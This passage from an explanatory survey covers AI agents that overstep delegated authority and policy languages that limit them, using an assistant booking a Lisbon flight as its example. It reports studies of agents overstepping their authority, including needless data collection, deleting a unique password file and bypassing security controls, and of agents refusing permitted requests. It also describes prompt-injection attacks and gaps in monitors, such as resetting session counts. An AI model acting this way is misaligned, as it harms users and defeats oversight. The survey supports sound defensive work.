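The 13 models overstepped in about 35% of runs on average, compared with 19.2% in AuthorizationBench. Much of the difference is probably due to how Cao and colleagues chose their tasks. They tested each task four times on each of two models. If fewer than two of the eight runs took a forbidden shortcut, they revised the task and tested it again, for up to three rounds. People then reviewed the tasks that still fell short of that threshold. Cao and colleagues call the result a stress test and say it does not estimate how common overreach is in ordinary use.

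What counted as overreach is also debatable, because the instructions contain no explicit prohibitions and the limits come from professional norms and company policy. For example, many sales managers would want an assistant to check a customer's history before writing to them. A human auditor judged the permitted route sound in only 14 of the 20 tasks checked. Still, in 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without overreach, so overstepping was usually avoidable.

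Collecting too much data was the most common fault for all but one or two models, and it mostly happened early in a run. Ana let her assistant read only booking confirmations, so it would be making this mistake if it read through her mailbox to learn which seats she likes, even if she was pleased with the seat.

### The wording and the software around the model

If agents overstep because the request doesn't state the limit, stating it should help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The test used 76 coding tasks, each in two versions that were identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user consented to.

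| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the paragraph | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

The effect is large, but the researchers had picked these tasks by hand. When they varied four other features of the tasks at the same time, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Ana can easily add a sentence such as "don't email anyone", and it probably helps, but nobody yet knows by how much. The result also matters for test design, because a prompt that spells out the limits tests whether an agent can follow them, not whether it can work them out from an ordinary request.

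The main part of the study has 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs across four coding agents. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a messy directory that includes an old file with the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the file. Rates of overreach varied greatly with the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before it continues. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, determined which runs counted as overreach. A human check of 50 runs found that the rules missed no overreach, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged contained none. These false positives all came from one kind of scenario.

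OpenHands looked safest on those figures but came out worst in *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping group. With the same Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overstepped in 42.8% of runs, compared with 19.6% for Claude Code. The researchers had changed their method to count any unrequested addition or deletion of a file, even one the user might have welcomed. They also added text that nudged the agent towards overreach, and devoted more runs to the kinds of task that had already produced it. Both studies found that the framework matters more than the model, but their results favour different frameworks.

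*SNARE* reports an overall rate of 19.51% across 10,000 runs. It calls this an elicitation rate, meaning how often its method could bring out the behaviour. The figure is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but this is a coincidence and does not confirm either result.

### Agents that do too little

An agent could score perfectly on all of these measures by doing nothing. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with 135 pairs of workplace scenarios. The request is the same in both scenarios, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other, depending on what the user is allowed to do or who wrote the document that asks for the action. An agent passes only if it gets both scenarios right.

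Without information about the user's rights or the document's author, the ten models passed 5.8% of the pairs, and on more than half they carried out both requests. With that information, they passed 49% but still failed to carry out 37% of the requests they should have fulfilled. When models gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive, even though the user had a right to it. Some of the other failures were less meaningful because each run ended after five turns, even if the agent was making progress.

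This error also harms Ana. If an assistant finds a €389 ticket but declines to use her card because payment details are sensitive, it stays within the authority she gave it but leaves her without a flight.

### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. The study used a language model to pick out 6,623 accounts of an agent handling delegated work in a way the user had not expected, and sorted them into 23 categories, six of which concern the limits of an agent's authority.

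| Complaint | Accounts | Share of all 6,623 |
|---|---|---|
| Took actions outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acted outside its role, such as editing when asked to advise | 52 | 0.8% |
| Started sub-agents, or gave them powers, without the user's consent | 42 | 0.6% |

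Other categories probably also include some overreach, since another 863 accounts describe an agent that ignored an explicit instruction. The most common complaint, with 1,017 accounts, was about agents that kept running without making progress.

Complaints about agents acting without asking outnumber complaints about agents asking too much by more than three to one. The actual difference in how often agents make these mistakes may be smaller, because people post about what annoyed or frightened them and rarely about a needless question.

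Mittal and colleagues checked how well the Reddit posts reflect experience by showing written scenarios to 73 regular users of AI agents. How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how often participants had encountered it, with a correlation of about 0.03 between the two rankings. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the individual figures are rough. Participants rated bypassed security controls the most serious failure, at 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and needless questions among the least serious, at 1.9. They also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice, which would mean that complaints undercount the most serious overreach.

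### From the sandbox to everyday use

Ana can't tell from these rates how likely her own assistant is to overstep. The choice of tasks raises the test figures. Every AuthorizationBench task contains some pressure to overstep, and the original 44 come from cases in which an agent had already overstepped. Most errands involve less pressure. Many real systems also block some actions or ask for approval, which the sandbox deliberately does not do.

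Other features lower the figures. The judges look only for actions listed in advance. Zhang and colleagues also limited runs to 35 turns and about five minutes, whereas people now leave agents working for hours, which allows many more chances to go wrong and more time for an early instruction to get lost.

Using a model as the judge seems a smaller worry. A person who labelled 100 AuthorizationBench runs without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 97. In one of the three disagreements, a user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person called this overreach and the model did not, but two people might well have disagreed about it too.

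Logs from real work avoid the artificial tasks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. With a language model they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 10.2% of these, the agent had gone beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. That comes to about 1,640 episodes, or one for every 12 or 13 sessions. A further and larger group, 38.3%, involved a broken rule that the developer had stated, though some of these rules had little to do with authority, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation. (An episode could belong to both groups.)

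About nine in ten episodes wasted the developer's effort and weakened their trust but did no irreversible damage. This is reassuring and fits the idea that disasters like the one at PocketOS are a small part of the problem. But the count includes only episodes that a developer noticed and objected to in the chat, so it misses unwanted changes that developers quietly reversed or never discovered. The true rate of overreach in these sessions is therefore probably higher than one in 12.

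In *SWE-chat* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which supplied 5,785 of those sessions, 87.5% of sessions received a success rating of 50 or more. These ratings are weak evidence that agents stayed within their authority, since the AuthorizationBench results show that an agent can do the job well and still overstep along the way.

Comparisons within a single study generalize better than the rates it reports, because whatever makes the tasks unusual affects both sides of the comparison. A stated limit will probably help Ana's assistant, and extra reasoning may not. To measure how often agents exceed their instructions in everyday use, researchers would have to randomly sample ordinary requests, record everything the agents did, and ask the users which of those actions they had meant to allow.

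## Languages for writing permissions down

A limit in a prompt works only if the model follows it. If ordinary software is to hold Ana's assistant to €400, somebody has to write the limit in a policy language, a notation with exact rules for deciding whether to allow an action. Her short grant already needs most of what such languages offer:

| What the rules have to cover | Ana's grant | Where the software gets the fact |
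|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and for whom | The assistant, for Ana | Login and credentials |
| Operation | Buying a flight, creating an event, searching mail | Name of the tool |
| Resource | Her card, calendar and mailbox | The connected account |
| Argument values and amounts | Lisbon, at most €400 | Arguments of the call |
| Recipients | Nobody | Address fields and guest lists |
| Time | 24 hours from the request | A clock |
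| Earlier actions | Only one purchase | A record of past calls |
| Passing the authority on | Not mentioned | A record of which agent started which |

The model writes the arguments of a call, which weakens any rule about amounts. If the assistant calls `book_flight` with a price of €389 and the airline adds a €30 card fee, a rule that checks the argument allows a €419 purchase. Either the tool must refuse to pay more than the stated price, or the software must get the price from the airline. The problem is worse with shell commands. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tether* that existing monitors assume calls with known effects and explicit targets, whereas a command that runs a Python script can read files and contact servers that the command doesn't mention.

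### Gaps and conflicts in the rules

Ana's terms do not cover handing the booking to another agent, so under default deny, Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, a second agent could do nothing with her card. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a policy system for agents, explains that under the opposite default, a policy would allow everything it did not prohibit. Even if a list of forbidden tools were complete on Monday, the assistant could use any tool that the calendar company added on Tuesday.

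Rules can also conflict. Ana lets the assistant create events, but her employer may forbid outside software from writing to company calendars. In many languages, a prohibition overrides a permission, whatever order the rules come in. Adding a prohibition can then only reduce what an agent may do, so the employer can add one without reading Ana's rules. But nobody can make an exception by adding a permission. If the employer bans all purchases by agents and later wants to exempt flights, it has to write the exemption into the ban.

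Most systems divide the work between an enforcement point and a policy decision point. The enforcement point intercepts the call, gathers facts such as who is logged in and what time it is, and passes them to the decision point. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer, and the enforcement point then releases or blocks the call. One decision point can serve many apps, and its owner can change a rule without changing any of the apps. But the decision point can base its answer only on the facts it receives.

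### Where these languages come from

Separate languages for writing permissions began to develop in the 1990s. *Decentralized Trust Management* (1996), by Matt Blaze, Joan Feigenbaum and Jack Lacy, presented the PolicyMaker system. Systems of the time typically used a certificate to establish a person's name, then looked up that name in an access list. A PolicyMaker credential stated what the holder of a cryptographic key could do, without needing the holder's name.

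Its successor, KeyNote (1999), has a small fixed language. Each credential names the key that grants the authority, the keys that receive it and the conditions. Ana could use her key to authorize the assistant's key to buy one ticket for at most €400. The assistant could then authorize a sub-agent's key, and the sub-agent's request would have to satisfy the conditions in both credentials. KeyNote has no prohibitions because the requester usually supplies the credentials and could leave out any that counted against it.

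Once agents can pass rights on, it becomes hard to tell who might end up with them. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general method can answer this. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights in the cells. Commands check whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, rows or columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that lacked it. The commands can make the table imitate any computer program, so that a given right leaks exactly when the program halts. A general method for detecting leaks would therefore also determine whether any program halts, which is impossible.

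A particular system may still be easy to check. The question becomes decidable if each command makes only one elementary change, or if no command can create new users, programs or objects. The second restriction, however, would rule out agents that start sub-agents. The undecidable question concerns rights that keep changing, and evaluating a single request against fixed rules is usually easy.

Designers of policy languages face a milder version of the same trade-off. Ana's employer might want to know whether its rules could ever allow a purchase over €400. There are too many possible requests to test them all, but a solver can answer the question if the language leaves out features, such as unrestricted loops, that would make it impossible to answer.

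### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among its adopters. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each rule has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that restricts the principal, action and resource, and optional conditions. In Cedar, the principal is whoever makes the request, which here is the assistant, not Ana. A schema defines the names that rules may use, so Cedar's validator rejects a rule with a misspelt action.

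An illustrative version of Ana's grant might look like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"travel-assistant",
  action == Action::"book_flight",
  resource == Card::"ana-card"
) when {
  context.acting_for == User::"ana" &&
  context.destination == "LIS" &&
  context.price_eur <= 400 &&
  context.purchases_so_far == 0 &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-12-08T09:00:00Z")
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"travel-assistant",
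  action == Action::"create_event",
  resource == Calendar::"ana-calendar"
) when {
  context.acting_for == User::"ana" &&
  context.guests.isEmpty() &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-12-08T09:00:00Z")
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"travel-assistant",
  action == Action::"search_mail",
  resource == Mailbox::"ana-mail"
) when {
  context.acting_for == User::"ana" &&
  context.subject_filter == "booking confirmation" &&
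  context.now < datetime("2026-12-08T09:00:00Z")
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"travel-assistant",
  action in [Action::"send_mail", Action::"delete_event"],
  resource
);
```

Suppose the assistant asks to buy a €389 ticket to Lisbon an hour after Ana's request. The enforcement point adds Ana's identity, the time and the number of purchases so far to the assistant's request. The request matches the first rule's scope and all five of its conditions, and the `forbid` rule covers other actions, so Cedar returns "allow". If the ticket costs €420, the price condition fails. No other rule permits the purchase, so Cedar returns "deny", and the app has to decide whether to ask Ana.

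The `forbid` rule has no effect today, since no rule permits sending mail or deleting events. It would block both actions if somebody later added a broad permission for all of the company's agents. The empty guest list keeps the assistant from emailing an invitation to Ana's sister.

Two of Ana's terms are harder to express in Cedar. She allowed the assistant to read mail only for the purpose of finding booking confirmations. The rule can restrict the search, but not what the assistant does with the messages it finds. The limit of one purchase depends on `purchases_so_far`, which something outside Cedar has to count, because Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose work depends on the order of actions.

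Cedar can compare attributes of different entities, so a company does not have to rewrite these rules for each customer. A single rule could permit a purchase whenever the card's owner is the person the assistant is acting for. *Brain API* found that a simpler notation without such comparisons, which could compare each field only with a fixed value, could express less than a quarter of Cedar's published example policies.

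Cedar's policy language is restricted, which allows policies to be analyzed automatically. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced open-source tools for verifying how policies behave. The tools can compare two versions of a policy across all possible requests instead of a sample. AWS also used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to verify a specification of Cedar, and it tests the working code against that specification. These methods cannot establish that €400 was the limit Ana wanted.

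### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes it as keeping policy evaluation separate from the application, which requests structured decisions from an engine that may be external or embedded. Its answer need not be a plain yes or no. Here is an illustrative rule for Ana's ticket:

```rego
package lisbon

default decision := "deny"

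decision := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "book_flight"
    input.args.destination == "LIS"
    input.args.price_eur <= 400
    time.now_ns() < data.grant.expires_ns
}

decision := "ask" if {
    input.tool == "book_flight"
    input.args.destination == "LIS"
    input.args.price_eur > 400
    time.now_ns() < data.grant.expires_ns
}
```

The Rego policy returns "allow" at €389 and "ask" at €420, which suits Ana better than a flat refusal. Rego can also look up the current time, which Cedar cannot. However, the policy author has to write the default and decide how rules combine, whereas Cedar fixes both. Rego's built-in functions can also fetch data from the web during a decision, and a solver cannot predict what a web server will return.

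### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a language specifically for agents' tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. Here is Ana's grant in Progent's abstract notation, again as an illustration:

```text
forbid book_flight  when { 400 < price_eur },
                    fallback request user inspection
allow  book_flight  when { destination = "LIS", price_eur ≤ 400 },
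                    fallback return "Not allowed"
allow  create_event when { guests.length = 0 },
                    fallback return "Not allowed"
allow  search_mail  when { subject_filter = "booking confirmation" },
                    fallback return "Not allowed"
```

Progent checks a tool's `forbid` rules before its `allow` rules. A €389 ticket does not trigger the `forbid` rule and meets both conditions of the `allow` rule, so the call goes through unchanged. A €420 ticket triggers the `forbid` rule, whose fallback refers the purchase to Ana. Without the `forbid` rule, Progent would still block the purchase, because it blocks any call that no rule allows, but it would use its default fallback rather than the one in the `allow` rule.

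The notation's conditions cover only a call's arguments, so they can't express Ana's identity, the 24-hour limit or the number of purchases. The surrounding software would have to withdraw the policy after a day. Progent lets a language model propose policy changes during the task, so it could remove the `book_flight` permission after the first purchase, but the model might not propose that change.

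Progent's main contribution is a check on such changes. It applies a change automatically only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, and otherwise requires approval. For each tool, a solver tests whether

$$\forall v:\ \Phi_{P'}(v) \Rightarrow \Phi_{P}(v)$$

Here *P* is the old policy, *P′* is the proposed one and *v* stands for the arguments of a call. *Φ<sub>P</sub>(v)* is true if no `forbid` rule in *P* matches the arguments and at least one `allow` rule does. Lowering Ana's limit to €350 passes the test. Raising it to €450 fails, because the solver can find a call, such as one for €420, that only the new policy allows. An injected message may lead the model to propose the higher limit, but the proposal still needs approval.

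Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. In these tests, a language model wrote the policies for each task, and the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies and expansions on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates on that benchmark were expansions, so reviewing them might be manageable.

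The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, an old model that is highly vulnerable to such attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so Progent lowers the success rate by fewer percentage points on a newer model. Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If an advertisement persuaded Ana's assistant to book a €395 flight when another cost €210, the booking would pass every rule in this section.

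Organisations can add fixed "generic" policies, which Progent evaluates before the task's own. The task policy cannot undo a generic prohibition or narrow a generic permission. If Ana's company lets all agents search mail, for example, her restriction to booking confirmations has no effect. A call that matches no generic rule goes on to the task policy, which may allow it. The combined policy can therefore allow more than the generic one does, although Shi and colleagues state that it never can.

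### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) bases its rules on events instead of permissions. Each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and what to do if they all hold. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The agent would therefore ask before paying a new colleague who is also called Bob. Other possible responses are to stop, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

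AgentSpec allows any action that no rule matches. Developers can write a rule's conditions as ordinary Python functions, which makes them very flexible but also means that no solver can generally determine what a set of rules will allow.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec catches over 90% of unsafe code. In their test, a coding agent produced 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The figure exceeds 90% only if two categories are left out, with 58 programs, in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw being tested for. Acting as the user, the researchers also let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules would probably catch a smaller share of risks that nobody had described. For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every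 hazardous task in ten categories, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

### Rules about earlier actions

Ana's limit of one purchase needs a language that can refer to the past. AWS's answer is Dogwood, which adds conditions on an agent's earlier actions to Cedar and accepts every existing Cedar policy. It can require that an event happened within some period, count events or add up amounts. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows a transfer only to an account the agent has looked up within the past hour. Ana could use the same form to cover a more expensive ticket, as in this illustrative rule:

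```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"book_flight", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ask_ana"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.price_eur: context.input.price_eur,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

It permits a €420 purchase if Ana approved that price for that card in the past hour. Her approval would not cover a €430 ticket, but it would cover a second €420 ticket unless another rule limited the number of purchases.

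A limit on an agent's total spending can fail when the agent makes several requests at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of an agent that makes three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requests stops the third. Similarly, if Ana's assistant tries two airlines at once, a rule that counts completed purchases allows both. But if the rule counts requests, a booking that fails at the airline uses up her one purchase.

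In AWS's hosted service, the count also depends on what counts as one session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history. An assistant that could choose its own identifier could therefore start new sessions and buy a ticket in each. An administrator can also reset the count by accident, because adding or updating any temporal policy ends all open sessions. A condition can cover at most 24 hours, which is just enough for Ana.

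Policies with these conditions lose Cedar's automated analysis, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. *LEANGUARD* (2026) recovers a different kind of assurance. Its policies use three operators on past events, each with a time window:

- `PREVIOUS` concerns the event immediately before.
- `ONCE` requires that something happened at some point in the window.
- `SINCE` requires that one condition has held ever since another event, for example that the price has not changed since Ana approved it.

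A Lean proof shows that the program evaluating these formulas always gives the answer their mathematical definition requires. The proof rules out bugs in the evaluator but not mistakes in the policy. *VIGIL* (2026) has similar constructs for expressing the order of events, but its rules only flag violations and never allow or deny an action.

Datalog, a logic language that began in database research, can follow a chain of events or agents of any length. Two illustrative rules establish who an agent ultimately acts for, however many agents stand in between:

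```text
ActsFor(x, p) :- StartedBy(x, p).
ActsFor(x, p) :- StartedBy(x, y), ActsFor(y, p).
```

The first rule means that *x* acts for *p* if *p* started *x*. The second means that if an agent started *x*, then *x* also acts for anyone that agent acts for. The second rule is recursive, but evaluation always ends if the set of facts is finite. Software can look for contradictory or redundant rules before anyone uses them, though it may miss some in recursive policies.

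*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks each action against Datalog rules and a record of earlier events. One of its test sets simulates an airline's customer service. One rule there refuses a booking with baggage if the customer never asked for any, which would settle at least one question that Ana's request left open. The agents had the airline's written policy both with and without enforcement. Adding enforcement raised the share of tasks they completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5%, and in a similar set of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. These gains fit Windley's view of refusals as useful feedback, since FORGE gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action.

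Results against attackers were more mixed. On AgentDojo, rules that track which text influenced an action cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Progent had a much smaller drop in task completion on the same benchmark, possibly in part because it writes a policy for each task, although the two studies used different set-ups.

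Sistla and colleagues criticise Dogwood and similar languages for keeping a history of events but no lasting labels on files. If an agent copies a secret file three times before uploading it, the policy has to reconstruct each step, and it can do so only for a fixed number of steps.

### Grants as data

None of this requires a new policy for every errand. Windley's *Delegation as Data* demonstrates an alternative with OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue used, and a Cedar policy set that never changes. When the main agent starts a sub-agent, it creates a record of the actions it is delegating, with any limits on file paths or commands and an expiry time. For each action the sub-agent attempts, the enforcement point:

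1. looks up the record that belongs to the sub-agent's session
2. checks that the record has not expired
3. checks that it includes the requested action
4. adds its contents to the request
5. sends the request to Cedar, with the sub-agent as a distinct type of principal.

Cedar then applies the same fixed rules, which refer to the record's contents. Ana's €400 limit would be stored in a record, and a rule would require the price to be no higher than that limit. Nobody has to generate and check new policy code while the agent is running, and revoking her grant would mean deleting that record.

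Windley simplified the important step of deciding how much authority to delegate. The main agent cannot delegate authority it lacks, but within that limit it decides how much to delegate, guided only by its prompts. If it gives a sub-agent all its authority, the policies will enforce a grant that is far too wide. Windley suggests that stricter settings could limit what an agent may delegate or require a person's approval.

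### AuthZEN

Ana's assistant might deal with one company that uses Cedar and another that uses Rego. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines how an enforcement point asks any decision point for a verdict. A request has a subject, an action, a resource and a context:

```json
{"subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "travel-assistant"},
 "action":   {"name": "book_flight"},
 "resource": {"type": "card", "id": "ana-card"},
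 "context":  {"acting_for": "ana", "price_eur": 389}}
```

The reply contains a true or false decision and may also include further information. App developers can therefore change the engine without rewriting the code that calls it.

The standard leaves the rules to each engine, including the default answer, the handling of conflicts and any memory of earlier calls. Two engines could therefore comply with the standard and still give opposite answers to the request above. As Zagidulin and Caballero note, AuthZEN also has no way to represent a chain of delegation. The name `acting_for` in this illustration is invented, and an engine will ignore that entry unless its rules mention it.

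### Central policies and ambient authority

Zagidulin and Caballero object to the whole approach. Cedar and similar systems make decisions based on who is calling, so they leave in place some of the ambient authority that caused Hardy's compiler to misuse its permissions. AuthZEN has the same problem because the authority still sits with a server that trusts identities. Zagidulin and Caballero also argue that making every request depend on a policy evaluation encourages attackers to target the identities rather than the policies.

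The danger is clearest when one assistant serves several people. Suppose it also works for Ben, and it follows instructions in a message in his mailbox to pay for his flight with Ana's card. The assistant has the same identity whether it is working for Ana or Ben. The Cedar policy above denies the payment only because it checks `acting_for`, and that check works only if the enforcement point sets the value from Ben's login and does not let the model fill it in. With capabilities, the part of the system that works for Ben would never hold a token for Ana's card.

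Windley's records reduce the ambient authority but don't remove it. The enforcement point uses the session to find the record, so everything in the record applies to every call the sub-agent makes, whatever text prompted it. Using these records is still much safer than letting the sub-agent inherit all of the main agent's powers.

The arguments for central policies are mostly practical. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that security designers should treat the language model as "an untrusted actor", for much the same reasons that David C gives. A policy at a gateway applies to all the agents behind it, however developers built them. Ana's employer can ban payments to a fraudulent agency with one rule, without finding every token that might allow them. Its auditors can read the rules in one place, and can analyse them if they are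 written in plain Cedar.

Zagidulin and Caballero are right that a rule which checks only the assistant's identity is unsafe. Their argument is weaker against a rule that also checks whose task it is and what that person granted, as long as trustworthy software supplies those facts. A company could reasonably use tokens to carry each person's grant and a central policy to set the limits that apply to everyone.

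## Working out a policy from the user's request

The policies for Ana's errand, written in Cedar, Rego and Progent's notation, depended on details she never typed, such as which tools the assistant may use. In practice, a person or program has to work out those details from her one sentence.

The permissions that online services already offer aren't tied to the user's task. Under OAuth, a service divides access into scopes, such as "read calendar events", and a credential lists the scopes it covers. IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, points out that a scope describes what is allowed but not the task it is for. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to transfer $100 to Bob, where the permission covers transfers in general. They propose that submitting a task should authorize only the specific operations it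 implies. The main difficulty is working out which operations a request such as "book a flight" implies.

Few users have the skill or patience to write the rules themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that set permissions for individual users. Twelve try to spare the user most of the work. Six of those accept rules in ordinary language, and the other six predict the rules from the request, its context or the user's past choices.

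### A policy written before the agent reads anything

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, have a language model write a new policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, works as follows:

1. A policy model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and the user's name.
2. For each tool, it writes whether the agent may call it, a condition on the arguments and a reason in plain English.
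3. The app can show this policy to the user for approval.
4. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy. If it refuses one, it gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

The agent reads emails and web pages as usual, but the policy model never receives them. A planted instruction can therefore mislead the agent without changing what it is allowed to do.

In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent emails from work. The policy model forbids deleting mail, and allows sending it only from Alice, to an address at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line. These rules are sensible, but they would block a reply with the subject "Re: server down". The written reason also doesn't match the condition, since the reason limits recipients to a list of known users while the condition accepts any address at work.com. If Alice approved the policy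 after reading only the reasons, she would allow more than she realised.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 handmade tasks involving files and email. Averaged over five trials, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with one that banned all changes. They also planted an email with a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except in the one task where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in urgent emails. The agent therefore completed about as many tasks with Conseca as with the ban on deletion, and Conseca blocked forwarding that the ban allowed. The test was small, with only 20 tasks and one planted email.

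Keeping the policy model away from untrusted text can deprive it of information it needs. If Ana asked for "the flight my sister suggested", the destination would be in an email that the model isn't allowed to read. Deciding which context to trust also takes judgment. The prototype trusts file names and email addresses, but Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an email address is long enough to hold an instruction.

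### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, object to letting a model decide permissions at all, because nothing guarantees that it will follow an instruction to grant as little as possible. In their system, the agent submits a plan listing its intended calls. A solver finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan, and the user approves any new ones. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

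The scopes come from each service's public documentation. One scope ranks above another if it allows every method that the other allows, plus more. Picking the narrowest scope for each call and combining the results seems the obvious approach, but it can grant too much when different scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore solves an optimisation problem:

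$$\min \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v \in C_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i$$

Here *x<sub>v</sub>* is 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise. *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set of scopes that permit call *i*, so the condition means that each call must have at least one selected scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.

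Suppose Ana's calendar service offers these three scopes, invented for illustration:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `availability` | See busy times, list calendars | 2 |
| `events` | See busy times; read, create, change and delete events | 5 |
| `calendar` | Everything the service offers | 12 |

The assistant plans to check that Ana is free on the day of the flight and then create the event. With *a*, *e* and *c* standing for the three scopes, the solver has to minimise

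$$2a + 5e + 12c \quad\text{subject to}\quad a + e + c \ge 1 \ \text{(see busy times)}, \quad e + c \ge 1 \ \text{(create event)}$$

The second condition rules out `availability` alone. The solver therefore requests only `events`, which meets both conditions with a total weight of 5, compared with 12 for `calendar` and 7 for `events` plus `availability`. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would have added `availability`, which also grants permission to list Ana's other calendars. The solver solves for the airline's scopes separately.

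This answer is optimal, but it still lets the assistant delete events, which Ana ruled out. The service has no scope that allows creating events but not deleting them, and none that sets the €400 limit. A finer policy would have to add both restrictions.

Counting methods is also a crude measure of risk. A scope whose only method empties a mailbox is rated less risky than one with five methods for reading it. Developers can substitute other weights, but someone must then decide how much worse deletion is than reading. Two sets of scopes may also tie for best, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope's description does not cover whether the best answer is unique.

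The solver still chooses scopes better than a model does. Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and had five models choose the scopes. The three commercial models matched the solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20% to 34%. But the best model, GPT-5, allowed on average only 3% to 12% more methods than the solver did.

Existing products had larger errors. Six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested scopes covering 12 methods when it needed only 5. The interface advertised read-only access, but the connector's permissions allowed it to change and delete events.

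### Two plans for the same flight

MiniScope minimises the access that a plan needs, and the agent chooses the plan. Suppose three plans would all lead to the same €389 flight:

| How the assistant learns Ana's dates | Extra access it needs |
|---|---|
| It asks her | None |
| It looks for a free weekend in her calendar | Reading her events |
| It finds the email in which she told her sister when she was coming | Reading her private mail |

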